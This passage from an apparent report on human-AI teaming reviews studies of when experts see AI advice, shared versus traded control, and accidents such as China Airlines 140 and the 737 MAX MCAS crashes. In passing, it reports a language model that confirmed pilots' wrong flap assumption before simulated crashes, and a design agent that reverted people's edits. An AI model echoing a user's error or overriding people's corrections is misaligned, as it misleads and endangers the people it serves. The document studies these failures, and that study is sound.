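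Most experiments have compared only the order in which the person and the AI make their judgements. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises several of them. People who saw the AI's recommendation first were faster and more confident, but they anchored on it more. People who had to decide first relied less on wrong recommendations, but experts who worked this way also made less use of good ones.

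Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found the same trade-off among 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's estimates with the image. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the estimates and could change their answers. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, they rarely revised their diagnosis and were less likely than the other group to ask for a colleague's opinion.

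The group that saw the AI's estimates immediately did only slightly better, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, because its members followed the wrong estimates as well as the right ones. Anchoring was minimal for findings that were critical or life-threatening to the animal. That is mildly encouraging for cockpits, although an X-ray, unlike a flight, doesn't change while someone is assessing it. Both arrangements also count as turn-taking under this report's definition, because the AI had finished before the radiologist began.

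### Thirty-two pilots and three diversions

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) compared ways to support pilots during diversions, when a flight has to land somewhere other than its destination. Thirty-two airline pilots each flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone. A tablet beside the controls listed the surrounding airports with their runways, weather, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. The researchers built four versions of this display and gave each to eight pilots. The last column of the table shows how many chose Hanover, the airport to avoid in one of the emergencies.

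| Version | In normal flight | Once the emergency began | Chose Hanover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI support | Nothing | A plain list of airports | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations only | Nothing | A ranked list with up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | A list with possible problems in yellow or red | The same list, with highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Both | A list with possible problems in yellow or red | A ranked list with up to three recommended airports | 3 of 8 |

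The recommendations-only version was close to turn-taking, because the pilot called it up after something went wrong and it gave an answer. With continuous support, the display assessed airports while the pilot flew, and the pilot could sort the list, inspect it and plan ahead. This was modestly concurrent, because the display responded to the aircraft's position and the pilot's choices but didn't hold a conversation.

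All the pilots faced the same three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed on the way from Geneva to London. The system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sensible choice that 30 of the 32 pilots made. Depending on the version, pilots with AI support decided on average 85 to 119 seconds sooner than those with the plain list. The smallest difference, for the version that gave only recommendations, was not statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

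The second emergency was a passenger's suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Of the 32 pilots, 31 chose Casablanca, which was the nearest airport and the system's recommendation. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). Many in the combined group had already settled on Casablanca in case anything urgent happened, so the recommendation confirmed their own plan. Pilots who saw only the recommendation needed time to check an answer they hadn't prepared for.

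In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the flight was due to land there. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and in the real event behind this scenario, Hanover had filled up. The system had no data on traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it did not account for anything not shown in the list. Even so, six of the eight pilots who received only recommendations chose Hanover without considering how busy it would be.

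Only two pilots in that group thought of the traffic. Both had ignored the recommendations at first so they could think for themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this forward reasoning, from the situation to a decision. In backward reasoning, a pilot starts from a recommendation and looks for reasons to reject it, and so easily misses a reason that isn't on the screen.

### What the comparison can and can't isolate

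Comparing the recommendations-only version with the combined version best isolates the effect of continuous presence, because both gave the same kind of recommendation once the emergency began. Other pairs of versions differ in more ways. For example, the version with only continuous support was present earlier than the recommendations-only version and also never named a preferred airport.

Even the best comparison leaves some doubt about what caused the benefit. Pilots with the combined version had a few extra minutes to get used to the display and read about the airports. A plain list available throughout the flight, with no AI assessment, might have given them much of the same benefit, but the study did not test one.

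The groups were also very small. The researchers compared each AI version only with the plain list, and only the version that gave recommendations alone led to significantly more overreliance (p = 0.02). They estimated that pilots using that version were six times as likely to choose Hanover without considering traffic, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 39 times. The same one-sided test gives p = 0.16 for the more relevant comparison, six pilots against three, so a difference that large would arise fairly often by chance. The confidence interval for the 82 seconds saved in the medical emergency includes zero.

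The two apparent benefits came from different emergencies. The assistant's continuous presence saved time over the Atlantic, where almost everyone chose the same airport anyway. It reduced overreliance near Hamburg, where the pilots had no time pressure and the versions didn't differ significantly in speed. So the study doesn't show that a concurrent assistant makes people both faster and less likely to over-rely on it in the same urgent situation.

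The benefits of continuous support were also easily lost. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine before choosing an airport. By then the aircraft had moved, and what they knew about the surrounding airports was partly out of date. In the closure scenario, many had prepared for an urgent landing, so their plans didn't fit the situation. In a real engine failure, a concurrent assistant would have to help the pilot update the plan during the shutdown without adding to the work of shutting down the engine.

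Four of the eight pilots who had only continuous support chose Hanover, although their version never recommended it. One reason may be that the display marked slightly wet runways in red at several other airports, including Berlin. The pilots considered these runways safe but found the colour hard to ignore. One said he had looked at Hanover because red "doesn't look so good". Pilots with the plain list saw the same runway conditions without the colour and barely mentioned them. An assistant can therefore anchor people by what it emphasises, even if it never states a conclusion.

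The "AI" in this study was a hand-tuned rule that scored each airport on criteria such as fuel and weather, then added up the weighted scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that the number of criteria made its reasoning almost as hard to follow as a neural network's. Such a rule is reasonable for studying how people react to a ranked list. But people might overrely more, or less, on a language model that can explain itself fluently or answer questions like "What about traffic?"

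### Doctors who diagnosed before or alongside an AI

People who first judge a case independently may still be influenced by an assistant when they make their final judgement. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested doctors with PULSE, an assistant that combines a medical language model with searches of the research literature, on 82 difficult cases of uncommon hormonal and related diseases. PULSE alone was correct with its first choice in 57.3% of cases. Residents (doctors in specialist training) averaged 23.4%, junior specialists averaged 34.6%, and a single senior specialist scored 65.9%.

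The researchers then tried two ways of working together, which they called serial and concurrent, with different people in each.

| | Serial | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Five junior specialists | Three other junior specialists and three residents |
| When they saw PULSE's answer | After making their own diagnosis | Together with the case |
| First choice correct | 47.6–56.1% | 45.1–62.2% |
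| Correlation between PULSE's answers and the doctors' final answers | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.75 |
| Cases where only one of the two was right | 6.1–14.6% | 12.2–36.6% |

The correlations were the opposite of what we would expect if judging first kept people independent. Huang and colleagues suggest that evidence from an AI pulls people strongly towards its answer when they see it after forming a view. They think the concurrent group treated PULSE as one more source of information.

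The correlations also measure final answers, which the serial group gave after reading PULSE's. These doctors made their initial diagnoses independently, then corrected between 35% and 47% of the wrong ones after seeing PULSE's answer, though they sometimes gave up a correct one too. Fogliato's radiologists, by contrast, hardly ever changed their minds. Perhaps experienced specialists looking for familiar findings trusted themselves more than junior doctors facing rare diseases did. PULSE also supported its answers with published evidence, whereas the radiologists saw only the AI's estimate for each finding.

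An independent judgement is useful only if the person keeps it long enough for someone to compare it with the assistant's. If a pilot picks Berlin and then switches to Hanover as soon as the assistant recommends it, the crew gains little from having two opinions. In PULSE's serial group, none of the five specialists using the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone. A few people in the concurrent group did, but others scored well below it.

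The comparison between the groups is weak evidence about timing. One group had five people and the other six, and only one included residents, so individual differences could explain much of the result. The serial group also looked at every case twice, which might have helped even without PULSE. The concurrent group received a finished answer, not one that changed as they worked, so the experiment didn't fully test concurrent interaction. The task also wasn't urgent. Junior specialists working alone averaged more than six minutes per case.

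### An AI that listened to emergency calls

A randomised trial in Copenhagen tested what happens when an assistant detects a problem but the person doesn't act on its warning. Emergency dispatchers there have to recognise from a caller's description that someone's heart has stopped, so they can tell the caller to begin chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, used a machine-learning model that analysed live calls and updated its estimate of the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the estimate passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's screen.

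The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019, before today's language models. When the model detected a possible arrest, a computer randomly showed or hid the alert. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the model had correctly detected an arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise the arrest in both groups.

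Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. In the group that saw its alerts, it detected the arrest an average of 20 seconds before the dispatcher did. But dispatchers often didn't follow the alerts, and 22 arrests in that group went unrecognised even though the warning was on the screen.

The redundancy formula counts a problem as caught once either party notices it. A more realistic version includes whether the person acts on the warning:

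problems still missed = person's misses × (1 − assistant's catches × warnings acted on)

"Assistant's catches" is the share of the person's misses that the assistant notices. If the person and the assistant each miss 10% of problems independently, and the person acts on every warning, the pair misses 0.10 × (1 − 0.9 × 1) = 0.01, or 1% of problems. If the person acts on only half the warnings, the pair misses 0.10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.055, or 5.5%. This is more than the pair would miss if their errors had a correlation of 0.3 but the person acted on every warning.

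The dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical, since only 17.8% of the model's alerts concerned a real arrest. If they had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, but they would also have sent about 1,500 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or roughly 28 for each additional arrest recognised. That might be justified because the treatment is so urgent, but a dispatcher who has just seen several false alarms can't easily tell which alert is real. Training dispatchers to obey the alerts would reduce the number of missed arrests but increase the number of unnecessary emergency responses.

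The dispatchers and the model also seem to have missed many of the same calls. Without seeing the alerts, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the model had detected, but only 77.5% of all arrests. The trial excluded some types of call, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but the gap suggests that the arrests the model missed were also hard for people to recognise. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes a later analysis of the model's errors that fits this explanation. Missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions, language barriers or callers who reported normal breathing. A second listener on the same telephone line can do little to correct a caller's mistaken report that the patient is breathing.

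### What followed the Copenhagen trial

Later research has added only a little evidence. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which a similar system recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. This comparison doesn't show whether dispatchers acted sooner because of the software. Lee and colleagues searched for studies published from January 2021 to August 2026 and found only two randomised trials of AI in emergency call-taking and dispatch, including the one in Copenhagen.

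The other, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), studied situations in Sweden where at least two non-urgent patients were waiting for the next available ambulance. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button. In half the situations, the system then marked the patient it rated at highest risk. Before sending the ambulance, the dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls. This was turn-taking, whereas the Copenhagen model listened and raised alerts during the conversation.

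With the system's advice, dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient who later proved to have the worst vital signs in 68.3% of situations, compared with 62.5% without it (p = 0.047). Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. The median time from selecting the patients to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 seconds without it, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. They warn that the main result is so close to the significance threshold that it can become non-significant when their software fills in missing data differently. Lee and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias.

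The dispatchers followed this system's advice 80.9% of the time. Always following it would have led to the correct choice in 72.2% of situations. The system also labelled its advice as high or low confidence, and the high-confidence advice was right more often (78.5% against 67.4%), but dispatchers followed both almost equally often. Telling people how confident an assistant is doesn't guarantee that they will rely on it more when they should.

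The two trials do not show that turn-taking works better than concurrent assistance, because each compared an assistant with no assistant and neither varied the timing. Their tasks also differed. The Swedish system compared patients who could wait, and it always had to choose one of them. The Copenhagen model had to find a rare event in thousands of calls, so even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms far outnumbered true ones.

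### What judging first costs in time

The argument for having the pilot judge first is that the pilot can notice things the assistant can't, such as the traffic heading for Hanover, and is more likely to think of them before seeing a plausible answer. One pilot in the diversion study described the same problem in human crews. He said that if a captain announces a favourite airport, the first officer will simply agree. He recommended asking for the first officer's view first: "Let the other one say it so that there is redundancy".

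Judging a case before seeing the AI's output can take longer, as it does when radiologists use software that finds lung nodules on CT scans. In second-reader mode, the radiologist reads the scan alone and then checks the software's marks. In concurrent-reader mode, the marks are visible from the start. *Pricing and cost-saving potential for deep-learning computer-aided lung nodule detection software* pooled reading times from earlier studies. Radiologists took 162 seconds on average without the software. Using it as a second reader added 33 to 41 seconds, while using it as a concurrent reader saved 77 seconds.

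The benefit of the extra time appears to be small. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment* describes two studies in which the share of nodules radiologists found was about two percentage points higher in second-reader mode than in concurrent mode. The review still describes concurrent reading as more practical for busy radiologists.

Newer work makes even the effect on reading time less certain. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, estimated that second-reader mode added 78 seconds and concurrent-reader mode saved 11, but neither difference was statistically significant. For concurrent reading, the confidence interval ran from about eight minutes saved to about eight minutes added. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time. Their radiologists may have avoided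 extra work partly by hardly reconsidering their first answers, and so making little use of the AI.

An extra 33 to 41 seconds would be acceptable for many decisions about where to land, but far too long for the startled pilot in the earlier example, who had high ground ahead and only five seconds to spare. In a case like that, it is worth accepting the risk that the pilot will follow a warning uncritically.

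For less urgent decisions, working concurrently can reduce the time needed to get an independent judgement. In an invented example, the pilot needs 40 seconds to choose an airport, the assistant needs 30 to rank the options, and comparing the two answers takes 10. If they take turns, the process takes 80 seconds. If they work at the same time and the assistant withholds its ranking until the pilot has chosen, it takes 50. In the second case, they perceive and work concurrently but still take turns communicating their conclusions.

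The assistant could still pass on facts during those 40 seconds, such as a runway closure, because withholding them would make the pilot's judgement worse. It would need to present them plainly, given the effect of the red highlights. It would also need a deadline for revealing its ranking, in case the pilot is too busy to choose. Several pilots in the diversion study suggested seeing recommendations only after making up their own minds, but the study didn't test that design.

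Zhang and colleagues note that forcing users to decide before seeing a recommendation reduces overreliance but makes systems less pleasant to use, partly because users get no help while they are deciding. A pilot irritated by the delay might name the first airport that comes to mind just to see the assistant's list. Continuous factual support would avoid some of that frustration, as would letting pilots ask for the ranking early when they are overloaded.

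The assistant's judgement also has to be independent of the pilot's. A language model that hears a pilot thinking aloud may adopt the pilot's mistake and repeat it with more confidence. In *A Pilot Study*, a simulator study by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, a language model confirmed a common but wrong assumption about the flaps for two pilots, who then crashed. A cockpit assistant could reduce this risk by giving its background model the facts the pilot reports, such as a vibration or a smell of smoke, but not the pilot's diagnosis or preferred airport. Separating reports from diagnoses would sometimes be difficult, because a statement like "the left engine has failed" is both.

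## When person and machine act on the same controls

A pilot can ignore bad advice from an assistant that only talks, but may have to work against one that also moves the rudder. Most of what researchers know about such conflicts comes from driving simulators, accidents with older automation, and human crews whose members pulled against each other. A few experiments directly compare acting at the same time with taking turns, but they tested steering systems, not assistants that converse.

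### Sharing control and trading it

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished sharing control, when a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, when they work on it at different times. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) applies this distinction to cars. Drivers trade control of the speed with adaptive cruise control, and share control of the steering with a wheel that nudges them towards the middle of the lane. They can use both systems at once. A warning is neither shared nor traded control, because the person still has to decide and act alone.

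In the engine failure, an assistant could trade control with the pilot, holding the nose straight by itself until the pilot took over, or share control by adding to the pilot's pressure on the rudder. EASA's rule against the two working on the same task at once allows only trading.

### Averaging two commands

One way to share control is blending, in which a computer receives both commands and passes on a weighted average:

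u = a·h + (1 − a)·m

Here h is the person's command, m is the machine's, u is the command that reaches the wheels or rudder, and a is the person's share, from 0 to 1. In traded control, a is always 1 or 0.

Blending works well when the person and the machine are trying to do the same thing. If a driver steers 9° left, the machine steers 11° left, and each has half the control, the car steers 10° left. When one steers slightly too far and the other not quite far enough, their errors partly cancel.

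Averaging the person's and the machine's commands can fail badly when there are two good options. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, with room to pass on either side. The driver steers 10° left and the machine steers 10° right. If the two commands are weighted equally, the average is zero and the car hits the obstacle, although either command alone would have avoided it.

Unequal shares don't necessarily help. If the car needs to steer at least 6° to get past, the driver must have at least 80% of the control to pass on the left, or at most 20% to pass on the right. Any share in between causes a collision. Shifting control gradually, rather than switching suddenly, goes through that dangerous range. The driver and the machine need to agree on a side before a computer averages their commands, or one of them has to give way completely.

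Blending the two commands can also hide the disagreement between driver and machine. If the machine's command doesn't move the steering wheel, the driver notices only that the car is turning too little. The driver naturally steers harder, and if the machine also steers harder in the other direction, the car still goes straight.

### Feeling the other party's force

Haptic shared control makes disagreement between the driver and the system easier to feel. The steering wheel stays mechanically connected to the front wheels, and a motor applies a force that the driver can follow or resist. The system can also measure the driver's resistance and change its planned path.

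This doesn't remove the obstacle problem. If the driver pulls left exactly as hard as the motor pulls right, the wheel stays still and the car hits the obstacle. But the driver can feel the opposing force at once, and can overpower the motor if its designers have made it weak enough. A strong motor can rescue a distracted driver, but it is harder to overpower when the system is wrong.

### The debate over driving

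De Winter and colleagues' article grew out of classroom debates in which Abbink defended haptic shared control and de Winter defended traded control. Abbink argues mainly that drivers who keep steering stay aware of what the car is doing and can correct the system when it reaches its limits. In a simulator study he cites, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had left the steering to the automation drove off it. In another study, drivers with haptic steering kept to their lane better than either drivers or the system did alone.

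De Winter replies that the benefits in ordinary driving are small. On a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when they steered alone and 7.4 centimetres with haptic steering. They also drove faster with haptic steering, at 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106, which could offset some of the safety gain. De Winter considers a sensor failure just before a curve very unlikely, and argues that designers should weigh such cases against the crashes that automation prevents.

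De Winter's best evidence comes from a simulator experiment in which a car had to swerve around a pedestrian. In the traded version, the automation steered and the driver's wheel had no effect. He used the results to estimate the number of collisions in 1,000 such emergencies, assuming that the automation steers correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%.

| Who steers in the emergency | Expected collisions in 1,000 emergencies |
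|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, with weak guidance | 228 |

Shared control did worse because it still needed the driver to steer correctly while surprised. The 99% figure is an assumption, however, and shared control looks better the more often the automation is wrong. When the automation steered into oncoming traffic or did nothing, drivers who shared control had fewer collisions.

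One study compared traded and shared control on a test track, where the same software steered a real car close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control could steer further away without switching it off, but they felt the wheel push back. Drivers preferred shared control, although Petermeijer, the third author, expects both to be annoying.

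Petermeijer concludes that trading control suits simple environments where the system can warn the driver well in advance, while sharing control suits more complicated ones where the system's limits are unclear. This is sensible, but it is a hypothesis, as the article acknowledges. Driverless taxis have since spread to several American cities, which supports de Winter's optimism about automation. But they have no driver, so they don't show how to design a car that still needs one.

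Abbink accepts that trading control works in airliners, because pilots have more training than drivers and usually more time. When an engine fails shortly after take-off, the pilot's time to react is closer to a driver's, so Abbink's argument for sharing control might apply there. But that argument assumes that people who feel a force on the controls will understand where it comes from, and pilots haven't always understood.

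### Two pilots on one Boeing 777

On 5 April 2022, an Air France Boeing 777 was approaching Paris in cloud, with the first officer flying by hand. He became worried about the aircraft's bank angle, which his own control wheel movements explained, and abandoned the landing. As he pulled the nose up, the captain thought it was rising too fast and pushed the other way, probably by reflex.

Both pilots of a 777 were on the controls at the same time for 53 seconds, according to *Dual inputs*, a review of such cases by the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA). The aircraft's two control columns normally move together, but they separate if the pilots' opposing forces differ by about 23 kilograms, so that one pilot can still fly if the other column jams. The columns were separated for 12 of the 53 seconds.

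When the columns are apart, the aircraft uses the average of their two positions. This blends the pilots' inputs equally, just as equal blending steers the imaginary car into the obstacle. During the rest of the 53 seconds, the columns were linked, and each pilot could feel the other's force, much as in haptic shared control.

Neither pilot realised he was fighting the other. FlightGlobal reports that the captain at first thought a jammed control was causing the resistance, and that there was no warning light or sound to alert the crew to the conflict. The nose rose to 24°, compared with about 15° in a normal go-around. The conflict ended after the captain announced that he had control, and the crew landed safely on their second approach.

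In 2014, an ATR 72 turboprop was descending towards Sydney when its speed rose suddenly. The captain took hold of the controls without telling the co-pilot, who then pushed in the opposite direction. The two control columns uncoupled, and the manoeuvre badly damaged the tail and injured a member of the cabin crew. Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB, warned that the aircraft handles differently when both pilots use the controls. The manufacturer disagreed that this was a specific problem, replying that designers of large airliners assume only one pilot is flying. That assumption would be wrong on every flight if an AI assistant shared the controls with a pilot.

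### China Airlines Flight 140

In the crash of China Airlines Flight 140 at Nagoya on 26 April 1994, the first officer and the autopilot of an Airbus A300 moved two tail surfaces in opposite directions. Both surfaces raise or lower the nose. The first officer controlled the elevator, a hinged flap that moves with the control column. The autopilot moved the horizontal stabiliser, a much larger surface in front of the elevator, which pilots or automatic systems adjust, or trim, to relieve the force on the column.

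The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes a landing approach in which the first officer and the autopilot gave opposing commands. At about 1,000 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around levers, which command the engines and flight guidance to abandon the landing. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its planned path. The first officer pushed the control column forward to get back down, then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode and commanded a climb.

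As the first officer lowered the elevator, the autopilot trimmed the stabiliser towards its nose-up limit, from 5.3° to about 12.3°. For around 30 seconds, the two inputs largely offset each other, which masked how far out of trim the aircraft was. But the stabiliser has about three times the elevator's area, so the pilot would eventually be unable to counteract it with the elevator.

A force of 15 kilograms on the column would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but no force would disconnect it in landing or go-around mode. Airbus had meant this design to let pilots override a malfunctioning autopilot, though they could override only its control of the elevator. The first officer also tried to relieve the force with his trim switches, which didn't work while the autopilot was on.

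The trim wheels turned with the stabiliser, but they were outside the pilots' forward view and hard to read in a dark cockpit. A sound that could signal the stabiliser's movement was off because the autopilot was engaged. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), from Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, lists the lack of a direct warning among the causes, along with the crew's poor understanding of the autopilot and unclear manuals.

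The crew disconnected the autopilot at about 700 feet, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling added thrust, which pushed the nose up because the engines were under the wings. The captain then took over without knowing the stabiliser's position and was surprised by the force on the column. He soon decided to go around, and the go-around added more thrust. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard.

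Three earlier Airbus flights had got into similar trouble and recovered. In 1993, Airbus recommended, but did not require, a modification that made the autopilot disconnect in go-around mode if the pilot pushed hard enough on the controls. China Airlines put it off, and regulators made it compulsory after the crash. In effect, the modification replaced an accidental form of shared control with traded control, in which a pilot who pushes hard enough gets sole control of the aircraft.

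### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was software that moved the stabiliser of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When a sensor indicated that this angle was too high, MCAS trimmed the nose down. It activated only when pilots were flying by hand, so they could believe that they alone were controlling the aircraft.

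On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20° higher than the other. The US accident investigators' report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), describes how the automated system MCAS responded by trimming the nose down, and the crew used the trim switches on their control wheels to bring it back up. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after the pilots released the switches, MCAS trimmed down again. This happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew didn't fully counter the final few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

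The pilots and MCAS took turns on the trim motor, but they shared control of the aircraft's pitch because the pilots were also pulling on the column. Fortune (2018) reported that they pulled with up to 100 pounds (45 kilograms) of force. MCAS paused after each correction, then reversed it, much as the design agent in Figma reverted people's edits. It could not treat repeated corrections as a sign that its own information was wrong.

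Earlier 737s had a protection against this sort of conflict. Pulling the column back normally stops the stabiliser from trimming the nose down, according to the official Indonesian report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Boeing had to modify this function to add MCAS. It had also more than tripled the original design's limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Pilots had little chance of knowing any of this because Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and training.

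Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem from the moving trim wheel, the dropping nose or the heavier column, and would then switch off the trim motor. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the captain's column shook to warn of a stall, and the displays showed that speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crew had several apparent emergencies to investigate, and the most important one, the trim problem, had no specific alert.

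Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the previous day. The captain handed the flying to the first officer, whose instruments were working. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was descending, and the first officer said the column was heavy. After three automatic movements, the captain noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and cut power to the trim motor. When he restored the power a few minutes later, the movements returned almost at once, so he cut it off for good. Switching the motor off and on again showed him what was causing the force. He was probably also helped by not flying by hand and by having someone else watching.

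The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 recognised the conflict in March 2019, but the aircraft still crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was already so far out of position that they had to keep pulling back on the control column. Flight data suggest that the trim motor's power was back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS trimmed the nose down once more.

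### Why a heavy column was not enough

The pilots in these cases could feel something resisting them but could not tell what it was. Drivers with haptic steering have an easier task because they know the system is there, and fewer things can make a steering wheel pull. A control column can feel heavy because of high speed, bad trim, a jam or another pilot. Even a movement the pilot can see may be ambiguous. The 737's trim wheel often turns by itself during a normal climb, and the captain who stopped MCAS later reported that the older system responsible for those movements was "running to the wrong direction". An assistant that applies force should therefore also show what it is trying to do, for example by displaying its rudder command beside the pilot's.

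Conflicts are harder to notice when the two parties move different surfaces. When they share a steering wheel, the driver feels the opposing force immediately. At Nagoya, the pilot and the autopilot each got the movement they commanded, and the danger grew until the pilot had no elevator travel left. EASA's rule would not necessarily prevent such a conflict, since a pilot who lowers the nose also changes the speed, even if the system alone controls the throttle. Designers need to check what each control affects as well as who operates it.

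An alert could help, though the evidence is limited. Airbus aircraft with independent sidesticks announce "dual input" when both pilots use them. After the incident in Paris, Air France searched its 777 flight data for simultaneous inputs and found 0.4 cases per 1,000 flights in 2022, nearly all of them brief. The rate on its Airbus fleet was 0.44. BEA says the warning encourages Airbus crews to report these events, which tend to go unreported on aircraft without one. The similar rates don't suggest that the warning prevents simultaneous inputs from starting, but the aircraft are too different for a fair comparison. The warning may be most useful for telling pilots who is opposing them before they start looking for jammed controls.

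### Air-Guardian and the pilot's eyes

MIT's Air-Guardian, described in *Towards cooperative flight control using visual-attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2023), uses a learned model to look for signs of trouble before they show up as a force on the controls. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking, and software works out which parts of the camera image most influence the neural network that can fly the aircraft. The pilot stays in control as long as the two patterns match. If they diverge, Air-Guardian intervenes, which amounts to reducing the pilot's share, a, in the blending formula.

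The researchers demonstrated the system with a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and a real quadrotor drone. These are useful tests of the technology, but the conditions are very different from those an airline crew faces when an engine fails.

A difference between the pilot's attention and the network's is an early but unreliable sign of conflict. A pilot who looks down to find out which engine has failed is doing the right thing, even if the network's attention is on the horizon. Intervening then could create a conflict where there was none. Air-Guardian could also miss a real conflict, because the pilot and the network can both attend to the same obstacle but steer to different sides of it. To detect this, it would have to compare their intended paths as well as their attention. It would also have to tell the pilot when it reduces their share of control, or the pilot might mistake the weaker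 response for a fault in the aircraft.

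## How concurrency changes handover

A handover transfers control, information, responsibility and the current plan from one party to another. When a pilot takes over an engine shutdown from an assistant, control means working the levers, and information includes which engine failed and what the assistant has already done to it. Responsibility is the duty to finish the shutdown, and the plan is what the assistant was going to do next and why. An assistant can take on the duty to do a task, but the pilot remains accountable for the whole flight, including the tasks the assistant does.

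Researchers don't appear to have compared handovers involving concurrent assistants with those involving turn-taking assistants. Most of the evidence on handover comes from automated driving, usually in simulators, and the best-established procedure comes from human crews.

### What "I have control" leaves out

Pilots hand over the controls with a fixed exchange, though the wording varies a little between operators. The pilot flying says "you have control", and the other pilot takes hold of the controls and answers "I have control". A pilot who needs to take over says "I have control" first, and the other lets go and confirms. Crews take strict turns because otherwise both pilots might fly at once, or each might assume the other is flying. The struggle on the Air France 777 ended after the captain announced he had control.

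The exchange makes clear who is flying and who is responsible for the flight path, but it doesn't convey the aircraft's state or the plan. At Nagoya, the captain took over without knowing the stabiliser's position. A pilot who has time can add a short briefing, such as "heading 240, climbing to 5,000 feet, left engine shut down". An assistant would also need to give a briefing like this when there is time.

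### Out of the loop

People who stop doing a task tend to lose track of it. If the automation then fails, they have to take over without understanding the situation, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. As *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* notes, Bainbridge described in 1983 how operators who have been attending to something else may not know what the task now requires.

Automating the collection of information can improve situation awareness, while automating decisions reduces it, according to *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). An assistant that gathers facts about airports should therefore leave the pilot better prepared to take over than one that chooses an airport and flies there.

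Researchers have studied the problem most thoroughly in cars. With Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to intervene at any time. With Level 3, the driver can read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a symbol. Level 2 is concurrent in perception because the driver and the car both monitor the traffic, while Level 3 is closer to turn-taking, with one very long turn for the car.

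### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from a request, or from an event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in the slowest condition had a 60-second countdown, so they probably took longer than they needed to. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over.

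These averages hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some individuals could have taken much longer than their group's average, and that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, therefore recommend adding a buffer to the time the driver is likely to need:

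time allowed = predicted takeover time + buffer

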